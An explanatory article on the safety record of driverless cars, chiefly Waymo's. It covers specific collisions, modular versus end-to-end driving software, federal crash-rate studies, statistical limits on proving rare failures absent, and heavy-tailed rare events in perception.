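# How self-driving cars fail in ways human drivers do not

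## How a self-driving car works and what counts as a failure no human would make

A self-driving car uses sensors and software to steer, accelerate and brake while nobody on board drives. Engineers and regulators use a narrower term, automated driving system (ADS), for hardware and software that perform the whole driving task, within set conditions, without human supervision. Driver assistance can also steer, accelerate and brake, but a human must watch the road and remains responsible. The leading American operator of driverless taxis is Waymo, which began in 2009 as Google's self-driving car project. Its cars had covered more than 200 million driverless miles by August 2026, according to Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026). These cars can drive well for very long distances and then make a mistake that an attentive human driver would not make, often when they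 encounter something rare.

### Two collisions with one pickup truck

On December 11, 2023, in Phoenix, Arizona, a tow truck was pulling a pickup truck backwards along a center turn lane. The pickup was at an angle, partly in the travel lane to the right. A driverless Waymo car came up from behind in that travel lane and hit the pickup with its front left side. The tow truck kept going, and several minutes later a second driverless Waymo car came up from behind and hit the same pickup.

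Waymo told the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety agency, in its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* (2024) that both collisions happened at low relative speed and injured nobody. Neither car was carrying riders. In a public post, *Voluntary recall of our previous software* (2024), the company attributed the collisions to a "persistent orientation mismatch" between the tow truck and the pickup, which led its software to mispredict the pickup's motion. According to the recall report, the wheels on the pickup's rearmost axle were turned well to one side. Since the pickup faced backwards, those would have been its steering wheels, and they kept it rolling off to the side of the tow truck.

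It is less clear why this produced a wrong forecast, because Waymo left the report's entry for the cause blank. A plausible explanation is that the pickup broke two patterns at once. Vehicles nearly always travel in the direction they point, and towed vehicles nearly always trail behind whatever tows them. Software that had learned either pattern could have predicted that the pickup would be out of the lane by the time the car arrived.

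### From sensors to steering

Prediction is one stage in the classical design, which *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (Nebot and Berrio Perez, 2026) describes as a sequence of separate modules, each passing its output to the next. Sensors come first. According to Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), cameras pick up street signs and the colours of traffic lights. Lidar, which measures distance with laser light, captures the three-dimensional shape of the surroundings. Radar tracks speed and works through heavy rain, fog and dust. A localisation module then compares the measurements with a stored map to find the car's exact position. The map also reduces the processing the onboard computer must do, leaving more capacity for whatever is new on the road, such as a detour or a temporary stop sign.

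Perception software finds the objects in this data, classifies them and estimates each one's position and speed. Prediction software forecasts where each will go over the next several seconds. Planning software uses those forecasts to choose a safe and comfortable path, and control software converts the path into steering, throttle and brake commands.

The Phoenix error can be traced down this chain. If the forecast has the pickup leaving the lane two seconds from now, the planner will treat the road straight ahead as free and choose it. The car can then hit the pickup even though every stage after the forecast works as designed. *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures* (2026) gives a simpler example of the same weakness, in which a misclassified traffic light leads to a wrong path and then to a collision.

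This can happen even with good sensors. In March 2023 a car belonging to Cruise, then Waymo's main rival, ran into the back of an articulated bus. Missy Cummings, a former senior safety adviser at NHTSA, described the case in IEEE Spectrum's *What Self-Driving Cars Tell Us About AI Risks*. Cruise blamed a model that had calculated the position of the bus's rear from the dimensions of an ordinary bus. The lidar had measured the position correctly, but the model discarded the lidar data.

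Driverless cars also rely on remote assistance, in which staff at a distance answer queries from a driverless car's software or suggest a path. They do not watch the cars continuously. Waymo explains in *Advice, not control* (2026) that its staff respond to requests from the driving software, which can use or reject their advice. About 70 of them were on duty worldwide at any time in February 2026 for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or one for every 43 cars. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, from the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, presents the findings of a Senate inquiry to which seven American companies described their arrangements. Remote staff generally do not steer or brake, though Tesla's can drive a car at up to 10 miles per hour. All seven companies refused to disclose how often staff step in. Remote staff can help only when the software flags a situation as difficult, so they have no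 chance to correct a wrong forecast that it does not flag.

### Separate modules or one network

Waymo could name prediction as the fault because its software produced a prediction that engineers could inspect. An end-to-end system may not produce one. In its purest form, a single learned model turns sensor data directly into a path or steering commands. Developers train the whole model at once by comparing its output with the driving they want, then adjusting every layer of the network, including those that handle the raw images, to reduce the difference. Nebot and Berrio Perez describe two phases of training. The model first learns to copy recorded human driving. Reinforcement learning, which rewards outcomes such as wider safety margins, then refines it on rare situations, many of them simulated. Tesla moved to this design in 2024 with version 12 of its Full Self-Driving software, replacing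 thousands of lines of hand-written code.

The case for doing so is that information gets lost between modules. Guan, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* that engineers may tune perception to detection scores that have little to do with good planning, and that planners may work from simplified descriptions that discard information in the original sensor data. For example, a box with a position, a speed and a heading is a poor summary of the pickup hanging crooked off a hook. A model with access to the raw images would at least have information about the hook.

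However, it is hard to find out why an end-to-end model did what it did. If such a model had hit the pickup, its engineers might have had no separate forecast to examine. Waymo took nine days to begin installing new software, and a fault that nobody can locate is hard to fix that quickly.

In practice the two designs have become more alike. Guan and colleagues call the term "end-to-end" overloaded, since many systems with that label keep explicit intermediate descriptions of the scene. They define end-to-end systems by training directed at the final driving behaviour. Waymo's current system has features of both designs. According to Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025), the company trains the components together, as in an end-to-end design, but the model also produces explicit objects and road features, and a separate onboard layer checks each path before the car follows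 it. Waymo describes that layer as a "hard backstop" against paths that risk a collision or break traffic law. Whether it would have prevented the Phoenix collisions depends on where it gets its forecast of other vehicles. If it uses the same wrong forecast as the planner, it would approve a path into the pickup.

The dispute is partly commercial. Srikanth Thirumalai, Waymo's vice president of onboard software, told Axios that pure end-to-end systems could not meet the company's safety bar at the scale on which it operates. Tesla, Wayve and Waabi are betting otherwise. The standards Waymo recommends favour a company with a 15-year head start. Nebot and Berrio Perez are more hopeful about end-to-end learning. They read the early evidence as a sign that it copes with the great variety of rare events on real roads, but concede that a model trained by imitation can struggle where examples are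 sparse or absent, which is why the second phase exists. A crooked pickup is a problem for both designs, but the architecture affects where the error arises and how easily anyone can find it afterwards.

### Who must watch, and where the car may drive

A wrong forecast matters less if someone is in a position to catch it. SAE International, an engineering standards body, sorts driving automation into levels from 0 to 5, and NHTSA's *Levels of Automation* describes the human's role at three of them. At Level 2, the system steers and controls speed, but the human is still the driver and must monitor the road throughout. At Level 3, the system drives, but the human must be available to take over on request. At Level 4, the system is fully responsible within a limited service area, and the people in the car are only passengers. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to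 Driving Automation Systems* (2021) uses "ADS" for any system at Level 3 or above.

The levels describe duties, though people often mistake them for grades of skill. In an earlier edition of the standard, SAE International (2018) noted that a driver who stops watching the road while using adaptive cruise control is still the driver, but is neglecting that role. Tesla's supervised software can drive an entire trip across a city, yet it counts as driver assistance because a human has to supervise it. The Waymo cars in Phoenix had no riders, but they were at Level 4, so riders would have had no duty to watch the road.

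A Level 4 system is designed to work only under a set of conditions called its operational design domain. NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE24016-2* (2024), a letter to Waymo, lists environment, geography, time of day and particular features of the road or traffic among the possible limits. A company can change these limits very quickly. In November 2026 California barred Waymo from the state's freeways because its cars kept entering active construction zones, and Waymo then withdrew from freeways across the country. Aguilar Prieto (2026) reported in *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* that the company had been using them in five of its 13 operating areas. Changing the limits can keep cars off a whole class of road, but it does little about the badly towed pickup, which was on an ordinary Phoenix street of the kind the cars were there to serve, because no operator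 can exclude such trucks in advance.

A maker that finds a safety defect must report it to NHTSA and remedy it free of charge through a recall. NHTSA's *Motor Vehicle Safety Defects And Recalls* defines a safety defect as one that poses an unreasonable risk and may exist in a group of vehicles of the same design. Makers start most recalls before the agency gets involved. In an ADS recall, the cars need not go back to a workshop. Waymo's filing of February 2024 covered 444 vehicles, all of which it owned, and reported that all of them had the defect. Waymo had finished updating their software on January 12.

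Sometimes a company issues a recall before new software is ready. On November 30, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reported two recalls that each appeared to cover Waymo's entire fleet of 4,488 vehicles. Waymo had already corrected one fault, a failure to stay stopped for police hand signals. For the other, driving into closed freeway lanes, it was keeping the cars off freeways for the time being.

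### The attentive-human test

A failure counts as one no human would make if an attentive human driver with the same view would not have made the error. "Attentive" here means competent, sober and looking at the road. Plenty of human drivers run into the vehicle ahead, but the Phoenix collisions are unusual by this standard. NHTSA applied much the same standard in its 2024 letter, part of an investigation that began with 22 reports of unexpected behaviour by Waymo cars. NHTSA wrote that several incidents involved "clearly visible objects that a competent driver would be expected to avoid". Waymo's cars had struck gates, chains and parked vehicles, among other objects.

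The towed pickup clearly meets the test. A driver coming up behind it would see a truck's body across part of the lane and would slow down or move over, without working out which way its wheels pointed. Ed Olson, chief executive of the driverless-vehicle company May Mobility, made the general point to Tech Brew that a 16-year-old fresh from driving lessons has seen very little but can reason through an entirely new scene. Nobody tried the same situation with human drivers, so the judgment about the pickup rests on experience, which is enough for a large object in plain sight. The test is much less certain at night or in glare, or where lidar gave the car a view that no human eye could have had.

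Failures that meet the test often have four other features, and these are worth separating because each calls for a different remedy.

The first feature of such a failure is that the car drives competently until it happens. Waymo's cars had driven more than 10 million miles without a human driver by February 2024, and nothing in that record suggested they would have trouble with pickup trucks being towed at an angle. Such failures also start abruptly, with no gradual decline in the driving beforehand. In June 2022, for example, a Cruise car began a left turn on a workable path, then braked hard and stopped in the middle of the intersection because its software had predicted that an oncoming car would turn. IEEE Spectrum reports that the oncoming car continued straight and hit it, injuring people in both cars.

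A failure may also come without warning to the people in or near the car. Waymo left the warnings section of its 2024 recall report blank, and NHTSA asked in a letter a few months later what warning, if any, people inside and outside the vehicle would have had. Finally, other cars can repeat the failure. The second Waymo car hit the same pickup as the first because both ran the same software, and the defect had not been fixed after the first collision.

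A failure can have some of these features without the others. A driver who has a stroke fails abruptly and perhaps without warning, but the next driver does not have one too. The incidents involving closed freeway lanes show repetition without surprise. Rivers counts eight between October 1 and November 6, 2026, and three more on November 9. By then the company had had five weeks of warning, though a rider in one of the cars may have had none.

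The test deliberately counts the errors that make software look bad and leaves out the many that make people look bad. No one is as attentive on every trip as the driver the test assumes. People drive drunk, exhausted or while using a phone. They look straight at a motorcycle and pull out in front of it. They also speed and run red lights by choice. A popular statistic, which *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures* repeats, attributes about 94 percent of crashes to human error. Cummings objects that NHTSA, the source of the number, described the driver's error as the last event in a chain and warned against reading it as the cause. Her correction is fair, but human drivers are still responsible for a great deal.

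Some cases are hard to classify because human drivers sometimes break rules deliberately. Shortly before the freeway withdrawal, a Waymo car briefly drove onto the shoulder while trying to overtake police who were slowing traffic with a rolling roadblock. An impatient human might do that on purpose, though an attentive driver would be unlikely to do it by mistake.

The test also does not measure harm. The Phoenix collisions did minor damage to vehicles, while drunk driving, a human failure, can kill people. A fleet could fail the test every week and still injure fewer people than the drivers it replaces, and only crash rates can show whether it does.

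## The safety record and what it can prove about rare failures

Driverless cars have a good crash record so far, at least at Waymo, the only company that publishes enough data to judge. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, found that Waymo's driverless cars had 68 percent fewer police-reportable crashes per mile than human drivers in the same areas and years. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American car insurers, produced the study. It covers about 50 million driverless miles between 2021 and 2024, none of them on freeways.

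### Counting the crashes a person would report

Crash records for driverless cars and human drivers are hard to compare because human drivers report far fewer of their crashes. Since 2021 NHTSA has required companies to report crashes of their automated vehicles, and until June 2025 that included almost any contact. Human drivers settle minor scrapes between themselves to protect their insurance rates, and about a third of crashes with injuries never reach the police. Comparing raw counts would therefore make driverless cars look much worse than they are.

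The researchers started with 1,692 federal records from all companies and removed duplicates, leaving 977 incidents. They then excluded incidents that happened off public roads, had a human driving, or were not really crashes, which left 736. They read the company's description of each one and asked whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police, ignoring the vehicle's expensive sensors and company branding. They answered "yes" or "maybe" for 159 incidents, 64 of which involved a Waymo car with no human driver.

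Waymo's cars had 1.28 crashes per million miles, against 4.06 for human drivers. The ratio is 0.32, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 0.25 to 0.40. Waymo's rate was 76 percent lower than the human rate in Phoenix, 71 percent lower in Los Angeles and 35 percent lower in San Francisco. It was slightly higher in Austin, but Waymo had only two crashes there. The mix of cities does not explain the overall gap. Applying each city's human crash rate to Waymo's miles there gives about 190 crashes in total.

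Teoh and colleagues concede that deciding what a reasonable person would report is subjective. It is reassuring that police involvement appears in 16 percent of the reports they coded as not reportable, compared with 42 percent of the maybes and 68 percent of the clearly reportable ones. They also counted every "maybe" as a crash, which makes Waymo's record look worse.

### Waymo's own figures and what critics make of them

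Waymo's figures are newer and more favorable. On its safety data page, the company reports 271.3 million driverless miles across five metropolitan areas through the end of June 2026. Compared with its human benchmark, Waymo reports 82 percent fewer crashes with any injury (841 fewer) and 95 percent fewer with a serious injury or a death (55 fewer). The second reduction implies about three crashes where the benchmark predicts 58, so it depends on very few events.

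One objection is that Waymo is evaluating its own safety. The company responds that its crash counts come from the federal reports, that anyone can download the data, and that its methods have appeared in peer-reviewed journals. The mileage is harder to check. IIHS had to use Waymo's figure, so even the independent study relies partly on the company's data.

The human benchmark deserves as much scrutiny as the crash count. Waymo raises the human injury-crash rate to allow for the 32 percent of injury crashes that go unreported. It also weights the rate towards the districts where its cars drive most, since dense districts tend to have more crashes per mile. The table compares that benchmark with the unadjusted rate that Teoh and colleagues calculated for each whole urban area. Both are in injury crashes per million miles, but the years and road areas do not match exactly.

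| City | Waymo's cars (Waymo) | Human benchmark (Waymo) | Human rate (Teoh and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 0.56 | 1.95 | 1.33 |
| Los Angeles | 0.86 | 2.49 | 1.73 |
| San Francisco | 0.67 | 6.71 | 1.27 |
| Austin | 0.52 | 3.25 | 1.42 |

In Phoenix and Los Angeles, the allowance for unreported crashes accounts for nearly all of the difference between the two human rates. In San Francisco it accounts for only a small part, and the rest probably reflects geography. Waymo's benchmark gives a 90 percent reduction there, while the IIHS rate, raised for unreported crashes, would give about 64 percent. Waymo's geographic adjustment seems right in principle, because its car replaces a driver on those streets. The reported reduction depends heavily on that adjustment, though the cars do better than human drivers under either benchmark.

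Empty cars also lower the injury figures, since a car on its way to a pickup has nobody inside to hurt. Teoh and colleagues found that 31 of the 64 Waymo cars in their crashes were empty. The share may matter more as the fleet grows. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports that nearly half of Waymo's miles in California now carry no passenger. Waymo replies that it counts injuries to anyone in the crash, inside its car or not, and that airbags deploy even when the car is empty. Crashes with an airbag deployment also fell by 82 percent, so empty seats cannot explain most of the gap.

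A more basic complaint is that the average driver is an easier standard than an attentive one. Changing Lanes' *Better Than Whom?* points out that an automated system gains a lot on the average driver simply because it is never drunk, distracted or tired. We can't tell from crash rates whether Waymo also matches an attentive driver. Waymo says nobody can calculate the crash rate of sober, attentive people because nobody knows how many miles they drive.

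In a July 2026 report, researchers at Hunter College and the advocacy group Open Plans instead compared Waymo's cars around the country with professional drivers, using New York's for-hire drivers. According to Gothamist, they found that Waymo had 1.5 times the for-hire drivers' rate of crashes involving a serious injury or death. Open Plans' *Robotaxis in New York City Could Spike Congestion* more cautiously describes a risk that robotaxis "may" bring more serious crashes. City Journal noted that the report largely concedes that Waymo compares favorably with typical drivers.

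Miller (2026), in *Are Waymos Really More Dangerous?*, objects that a single crash makes up a third of the statistical case that they are, which means the case rests on three crashes. In January 2025, a human driving a Tesla at 98 miles per hour hit a line of cars waiting at a red light in San Francisco. The impact killed someone in one of those cars and pushed that car into an empty Waymo. With only three observed crashes, the true rate could be anywhere from a fifth of the observed rate to almost three times it, so the ratio of 1.5 could be anywhere from 0.3 to 4. Waymo's own count of three serious crashes is just as uncertain, but the benchmark for that count is 58, so even the pessimistic end of the range is a reduction of about 85 percent.

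This evidence covers only Waymo, not Tesla, Zoox or any other company. Axios' *Autonomous vehicles' blind spot* (2026) reports that the other companies do not share their mileage, and without it nobody can calculate a meaningful crash rate. IIHS wants NHTSA to require them all to disclose it. Waymo also supports better reporting, which is easy for it because its numbers are good. In IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the institute's president, David Harkey, says the cars are safer than human drivers "on a limited scale", which seems about right.

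### How the mix of crashes differs

*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) works around the missing mileage by comparing the types of crashes that happened rather than how often they happened. This method doesn't require mileage data, so the study can include every company that files federal reports. Jang used 828 incidents from 2021 to 2024 and compared the 576 that had no human driver on board with a national sample of police-reported crashes. Jang used a language model, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, to classify each incident into one of the federal crash types based on the company's description.

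Because the gap in reporting is a problem here too, Jang tried several definitions of a reportable crash. Some required an injury, an airbag deployment or a tow, while others included any crash a reasonable person would report. Jang counted a difference as a finding only if it held under every definition, and two differences did.

Crashes in which one vehicle turns across another's path, typically by turning left in front of oncoming traffic, made up a smaller share of driverless crashes than of human crashes. The driverless share was 0.23 to 0.46 times the human share, depending on the definition. For single-vehicle crashes, such as running off the road or into a pole, it was 0.19 to 0.56 times the human share. These ratios compare shares of crashes, so they do not show by themselves that such crashes are rare per mile. In the IIHS rates, however, Waymo had 85 percent fewer single-vehicle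 crashes per mile than human drivers, a bigger drop than for crashes overall.

Driverless cars also seldom run into the vehicle ahead. Every two-vehicle rear-end crash has one striking vehicle and one struck vehicle, so the ratio of striking to struck vehicles across all human traffic is 1. Jang found a ratio of 0.121 for the automated cars, with a confidence interval of 0.05 to 0.23, which means they struck another vehicle about once for every eight times they were struck. The ratio without Waymo is similar, at 0.143, but the sample is so small that it could be anywhere from zero to 0.45.

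This method estimates how much a vehicle is on the road from how often it gets hit. It would make automated cars look safer than they are if they provoked collisions from behind, for example by braking for no reason. Jang checked for this bias by comparing how many cars were stationary at the moment of impact in rear-end crashes. The figures were 52 percent for automated cars and 65 percent for human-driven ones, which gives no sign of the bias.

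The pattern is very different in other crash types. The automated car was stationary in 65 percent of sideswipes between vehicles going the same way, compared with 6 percent for human-driven vehicles in the same position. The shares were 42 and 5 percent when a vehicle turned into another's path, and 20 percent and less than half a percent when two vehicles crossed at right angles. We can't tell from these shares alone whether the automated cars were waiting cautiously when others hit them or had stopped where nobody expected, like the Cruise car that halted in the middle of its left turn in 2022.

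The language model is more reliable for some findings than for others. Its crash types matched the federal data fields in 74 percent of the cases Jang could check. Its errors don't weaken the finding on single-vehicle crashes, because it found all 59 known cases and wrongly added some others, so the real share is even lower. The finding on turning crashes is less certain because no federal field records them directly. To set an upper limit without the model, Jang counted every crash in which either vehicle was turning left or making a U-turn. The ratio stayed below 1 in most versions of this test, but rose above 1 after Jang reweighted the human crashes to match the conditions in which automated cars drive.

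The companies write the crash descriptions, which also affects the results. In 26 crashes, the recorded points of contact showed that the automated car struck the other party. Given only the descriptions, the model identified the automated car as the striking vehicle in seven of them, although its instructions were to ignore fault and go by the geometry. Jang therefore took the 0.121 ratio from the recorded contact points. The model also rated 18 percent of crashes with a deployed airbag as too minor to report, because the descriptions didn't mention the airbag.

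Neither study has a category for errors that an attentive human would not make. Hitting a pickup that hangs crooked behind a tow truck would count as an ordinary collision between vehicles. The closest thing to a count comes from Teoh and colleagues, who judged who contributed most to each of the 64 driverless Waymo crashes. They named the Waymo car in five and thought it possible in another five. Ten crashes in 50 million miles is one every 5 million miles, but some of the ten probably involved mistakes that people make too. The ten might also leave out crashes in which a strange stop by the Waymo car led someone else to hit it.

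### A modelled driver in Santa Monica

Nobody can measure the crash rate of attentive drivers, so Waymo models an attentive driver instead. Waymo (2022) introduced a way to estimate how quickly a driver responds when a crash is imminent. The modeled driver is sober and already looking at the hazard. In January 2026 the company used such a model to defend its car after a collision with a child.

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal accident investigator, describes a Waymo collision in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026). The car was empty, having just dropped off a passenger at an elementary school in Santa Monica, California, at about 8:30 in the morning. It turned left and drove north at 17 miles per hour past a queue of five vehicles facing the other way. A nine-year-old girl got out of the last vehicle and ran across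 the road between it and a large SUV. The Waymo braked but hit her near its front right headlight. She reported minor injuries and did not need to go to hospital.

Waymo (2026) stated that its car detected the girl as soon as she began to emerge from behind the SUV and slowed to under 6 miles per hour before hitting her. Waymo estimated from a model that a fully attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 miles per hour. In preliminary findings from March 2026, the NTSB confirmed that the car was travelling at 17 miles per hour before it braked. The NTSB did not give a speed at impact or assess Waymo's estimate for a human driver, and it has not yet named a probable cause. NHTSA has opened its own investigation.

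Waymo's claim is plausible. If both drivers start at 17 miles per hour and brake equally hard, as in an emergency stop on a dry road, the human would hit the child at 14 miles per hour after braking only about 0.3 seconds later than the car did. A computer that monitors the road constantly could easily brake that much sooner.

The weak point of the comparison is the starting speed. Waymo puts the human in "this same situation", which presumably means at the same 17 miles per hour. The modelled driver reacts well once the child appears, but an attentive driver may also slow down before then. A driver who reacted as slowly as the modelled one but passed the queue at 12 miles per hour would have stopped before reaching the girl if she had appeared at the same distance.

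There were reasons to slow down. NHTSA's summary, quoted by The Autopian, mentions other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles nearby, and a 15-mile-per-hour zone had ended only about 40 feet before the point of impact. But the limit at that point was 25, and the car was already well below it. The Autopian's writer thought a human would probably have hit the child too. Axios' *Robot vs. human* (2026) also warned that the comparison was "not that simple". Settling the question would require measuring how fast attentive people actually drive past a school queue, which a model of reaction times cannot show.

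### What a clean record can prove

A fleet can also drive many miles without a particular kind of failure. To see how much that proves, suppose that a car has the same small chance *p* of that failure in every mile, independently of every other mile. The chance of driving *n* miles with no failure is then (1 − *p*)^*n*, which is very close to e^(−*pn*) for small *p*.

The usual 95 percent upper bound on the failure rate per mile is the value of *p* at which a clean record would have had only a 5 percent chance. Setting e^(−*pn*) equal to 0.05 gives *pn* = ln 20, or about 3. So after *n* miles with no failures, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, which statisticians call the rule of three. For example, after 3 million miles with no failures, the true rate could still be as high as one failure every million miles.

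Deaths are the hardest outcome to test because they are so rare. Skeptic's *Driverless Cars and Human Error* gives NHTSA's figure for 2024 as 1.19 deaths per 100 million miles. By the rule of three (3/*n*), a fleet would need to drive about 252 million miles without a death to show even that it is no worse than average. Teoh and colleagues studied 50 million miles with no fatal crash. By the same rule, that record is compatible with a rate as high as 6 deaths per 100 million miles, about five times the national rate.

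Waymo passed 252 million miles in the spring of 2026, but its record includes a fatal crash. The speeding Tesla in San Francisco killed someone in a crash that involved a Waymo car, and these comparisons count crashes regardless of fault. One fatal crash raises the bound from 3/*n* to about 4.7/*n* and the required distance to about 400 million miles.

The result also depends on which human rate is used. The national figure counts deaths and includes freeways and country roads. On the city streets in the IIHS study, human-driven vehicles were in about 2.2 fatal crashes per 100 million miles. Compared with that rate, a record of only one fatal crash in 271 million miles would be enough to show that Waymo's rate is lower. But Waymo does not publish a separate count of fatal crashes, and it says it has not yet driven enough miles for a statistically significant result. *Are Autonomous Vehicles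 Safer Than Human Drivers?* (Zipper, 2026) answers "We Don't Know" in its headline, which is still fair for deaths.

In the meantime, Waymo has reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, and simulated them with its software in place of one of the drivers. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82 percent when it replaced the other driver. This is useful evidence about human errors, but because the simulated crashes all happened to human drivers, they cannot include a crash that only software would cause.

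The problem of mileage was clear long before these fleets existed. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), whose abstract Bruce Schneier reprints in *AI vs. Human Drivers*, Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock calculated that autonomous vehicles would have to drive from hundreds of millions to hundreds of billions of miles to demonstrate their reliability. The low end follows from the rule of three, and the high end comes from requiring more precision. Estimating a death rate to within 20 percent takes about 96 deaths, or 8 billion miles at the national rate, while estimating it to within 5 percent takes about 1,500 deaths and 130 billion miles.

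Kalra and Paddock expected that existing fleets would need tens and sometimes hundreds of years to drive such distances. Waymo's *From the road* (2026) put the total at more than 220 million miles by the end of March, so the fleet had added about 50 million in three months. At that pace, Waymo would drive 252 million miles in 15 months, much sooner than Kalra and Paddock expected, but 8 billion miles would still take 40 years.

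However, the rule of three assumes a fixed failure rate, and the cars do not stay the same for 40 years, or even for 15 months. Any software update can change the rate by removing an old fault or adding a new one, and the miles driven by earlier versions give little evidence of which it did. If a release is in use for three months without a death, it covers only about 50 million miles, and the upper bound on its death rate is back at 6 per 100 million miles.

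Waymo argues that it can pool data across software releases because researchers do the same for older technologies such as automatic emergency braking, and because recent miles make up most of its total. This argument is reasonable for estimating how much good the fleet has done so far, but weaker for judging whether the current software is safe. For the latter, Waymo points to the checks it makes before each release.

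Waymo's comparison also leaves out some of the places where its cars now drive. It covers surface streets in five areas, which don't include Dallas or Houston, where Waymo opened its service to everyone in August 2026. The formula also assumes that miles are independent, which is sometimes untrue. Two Waymo cars hit the same pickup within minutes of each other because of a single fault. Clusters like this leave more uncertainty than the formula allows for.

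### A failure once in 10 million miles

A hypothetical fault makes a car do something no attentive driver would do, on average once every 10 million miles. Waymo has said its fleet drives more than 4 million miles a week. At that rate, the fault would occur about every two and a half weeks, or 21 times a year. There may be a video of it each time, and people who follow the news could easily conclude that the cars do this constantly.

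A person who rides 14,000 miles a year, roughly what an American driver covers, would encounter the fault about once in 700 years. Over 50 years of riding, the chance of encountering it at all is about 7 percent. The fleet encounters it far more often because it covers in a week what this rider would cover in nearly 300 years.

The rider's own experience therefore provides almost no evidence about such a fault. After ten years and 140,000 miles without a failure, a rider using the rule of three still could not rule out a failure rate of one every 47,000 miles. That is more than 200 times the rate of the car in the example.

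Before launch, developers would have to drive 30 million miles to have a 95 percent chance of encountering a fault that occurs on average once every 10 million miles. The full fleet drives that far in under two months, but a few dozen test cars would need many years. Some faults will therefore first appear when the public is on board or nearby.

A low crash rate also doesn't show that the fault is absent. Waymo's benchmark for human drivers is 0.21 serious-injury crashes per million miles, or about one every 5 million miles. If the fault seriously injured someone every time it occurred, and the cars had no other serious crashes, their rate would still be only half the human one. The fleet would be safer than the drivers it replaced, but it would still seriously injure about 21 people a year in ways that look inexplicable. Many kinds of rare event happen on the road, so a fleet may have several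 such faults at once.

### Dangerous acts that hit nothing

Crash statistics count only collisions. A car that runs a red light through an empty intersection adds miles but no crash, so its crash rate falls slightly. Entering closed freeway lanes or illegally passing a stopped school bus also goes uncounted unless there is a collision. The IIHS and Waymo comparisons would exclude the freeway cases even then, because both cover only surface streets.

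Waymo's comparison also leaves out crashes in which nothing touched the Waymo car, even where the car allegedly contributed to a collision between others. This is sound, because police data also omit a human driver's vehicle if nothing touched it. But if a driverless car stops abruptly and two vehicles behind it collide while avoiding it, the crash does not count against the driverless car.

Making the comparison fair removes more of the evidence. Teoh and colleagues set aside 78 percent of their 736 crashes as too minor for a person to report, and had already excluded events such as a parking gate's arm coming down on a car. These exclusions suited their purpose, but a slow scrape against a gate or a chain, of the kind NHTSA began investigating in 2024, may be the clearest sign that a car has failed to recognize what is in front of it. In June 2025 NHTSA raised the threshold for reporting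 property damage, which makes small, strange errors harder to find even as it helps researchers compare crash rates.

Many dangerous events could be missing from the crash record. Suppose a fault makes a car do something dangerous once every 100,000 miles, and one in a hundred of these acts ends in a collision. Collisions would then happen once every 10 million miles, as in the earlier example. A fleet that drives 4 million miles a week would commit the dangerous act about 40 times a week but have a collision on record only once every two and a half weeks.

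## Why rare objects and scenes defeat learned perception

Perception software learns from recorded examples and works well on things that resemble them. It is less reliable with unfamiliar things, such as a sofa on a freeway, a chain across a driveway or a person pushing a bicycle across a dark avenue. Each of these is rare, but there are so many kinds of rare objects and scenes that a large fleet keeps encountering some that were missing from its training data, however far it drives.

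### The heavy tail

Statisticians call a distribution heavy-tailed when many kinds of event are each very rare but together common enough to matter. In *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, Phil Koopman draws on about 30 years of work on self-driving safety and compares the problem to a lottery. A sample of a million Powerball tickets would almost certainly contain no grand prize, the outcome people care about most. Severe crashes are similarly scarce in driving data.

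Distribution shift is a different problem, in which overall conditions on the road differ from those in the training data. Koopman imagines a system trained on dry days and wet days. A frozen road is far outside its training data. A damp road after rain is somewhere between dry and wet, and the system might treat it as either. Poor visibility can cause the same problem. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) concerns a suspected failure of Tesla's supervised software to detect that its view had degraded.

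When engineers know how road conditions will differ from the training data, as with ice or damp roads, they can reduce the gap by collecting more data. Rare cases are harder because nobody has a list of what to collect. Sometimes the objects in a scene are all common and only their combination is rare. A person with a hand on the pole of a stop sign may be a pedestrian resting or a construction worker holding the sign. The car should stop and then go in the first case, but in the second it must wait until the worker turns the sign around. Any decent training set contains people, poles and stop signs, but it may have too few examples of this combination.

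Alan Turing devised a simple way to estimate how much of the tail remains unseen, which the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953. Suppose a fleet logs *N* unusual events and engineers sort them into kinds. If *N*₁ of those kinds have appeared exactly once, the chance that the next unusual event is of a new kind is about *N*₁/*N*. The estimate comes from removing one event from the log at random and checking whether its kind appears among the rest. It will be absent only if that kind occurred once, which is true of *N*₁ of the *N* events.

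The table applies the estimate to an invented tail in which the second most common kind is a quarter as frequent as the first, the third is a ninth as frequent, and so on.

| Unusual events logged | Kinds seen exactly once | Chance that the next event is a new kind |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 22 | 2.2% |
| 4,000 | 44 | 1.1% |
| 16,000 | 87 | 0.55% |
| 64,000 | 175 | 0.27% |

With a heavy tail, extra miles help less and less. The fleet must quadruple its total mileage to halve the chance that the next unusual event is of a new kind. If there were just 1,000 kinds of unusual event, all equally common, that chance would be about one in 9 million after 16,000 events, and more miles would solve the problem quickly.

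As a fleet grows, it can even meet new kinds of events more often. In 2025 NHTSA reported that Waymo's system had passed 100 million miles and was adding about 2 million a week. By mid-2026 the total was 271 million and the weekly mileage was rising past 4 million. With the invented tail above, the chance that a given unusual event was of a new kind would have fallen by about 40 percent over that period. But the fleet would have had twice as many unusual events each week, so it would have met about a fifth more new kinds per week.

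The real tail could be lighter or heavier than this one. The estimate also depends on how finely engineers sort events into kinds, and it assumes the world stays the same. A new city or a new type of scooter adds kinds of events that are missing from the old log.

### Wrong and confident

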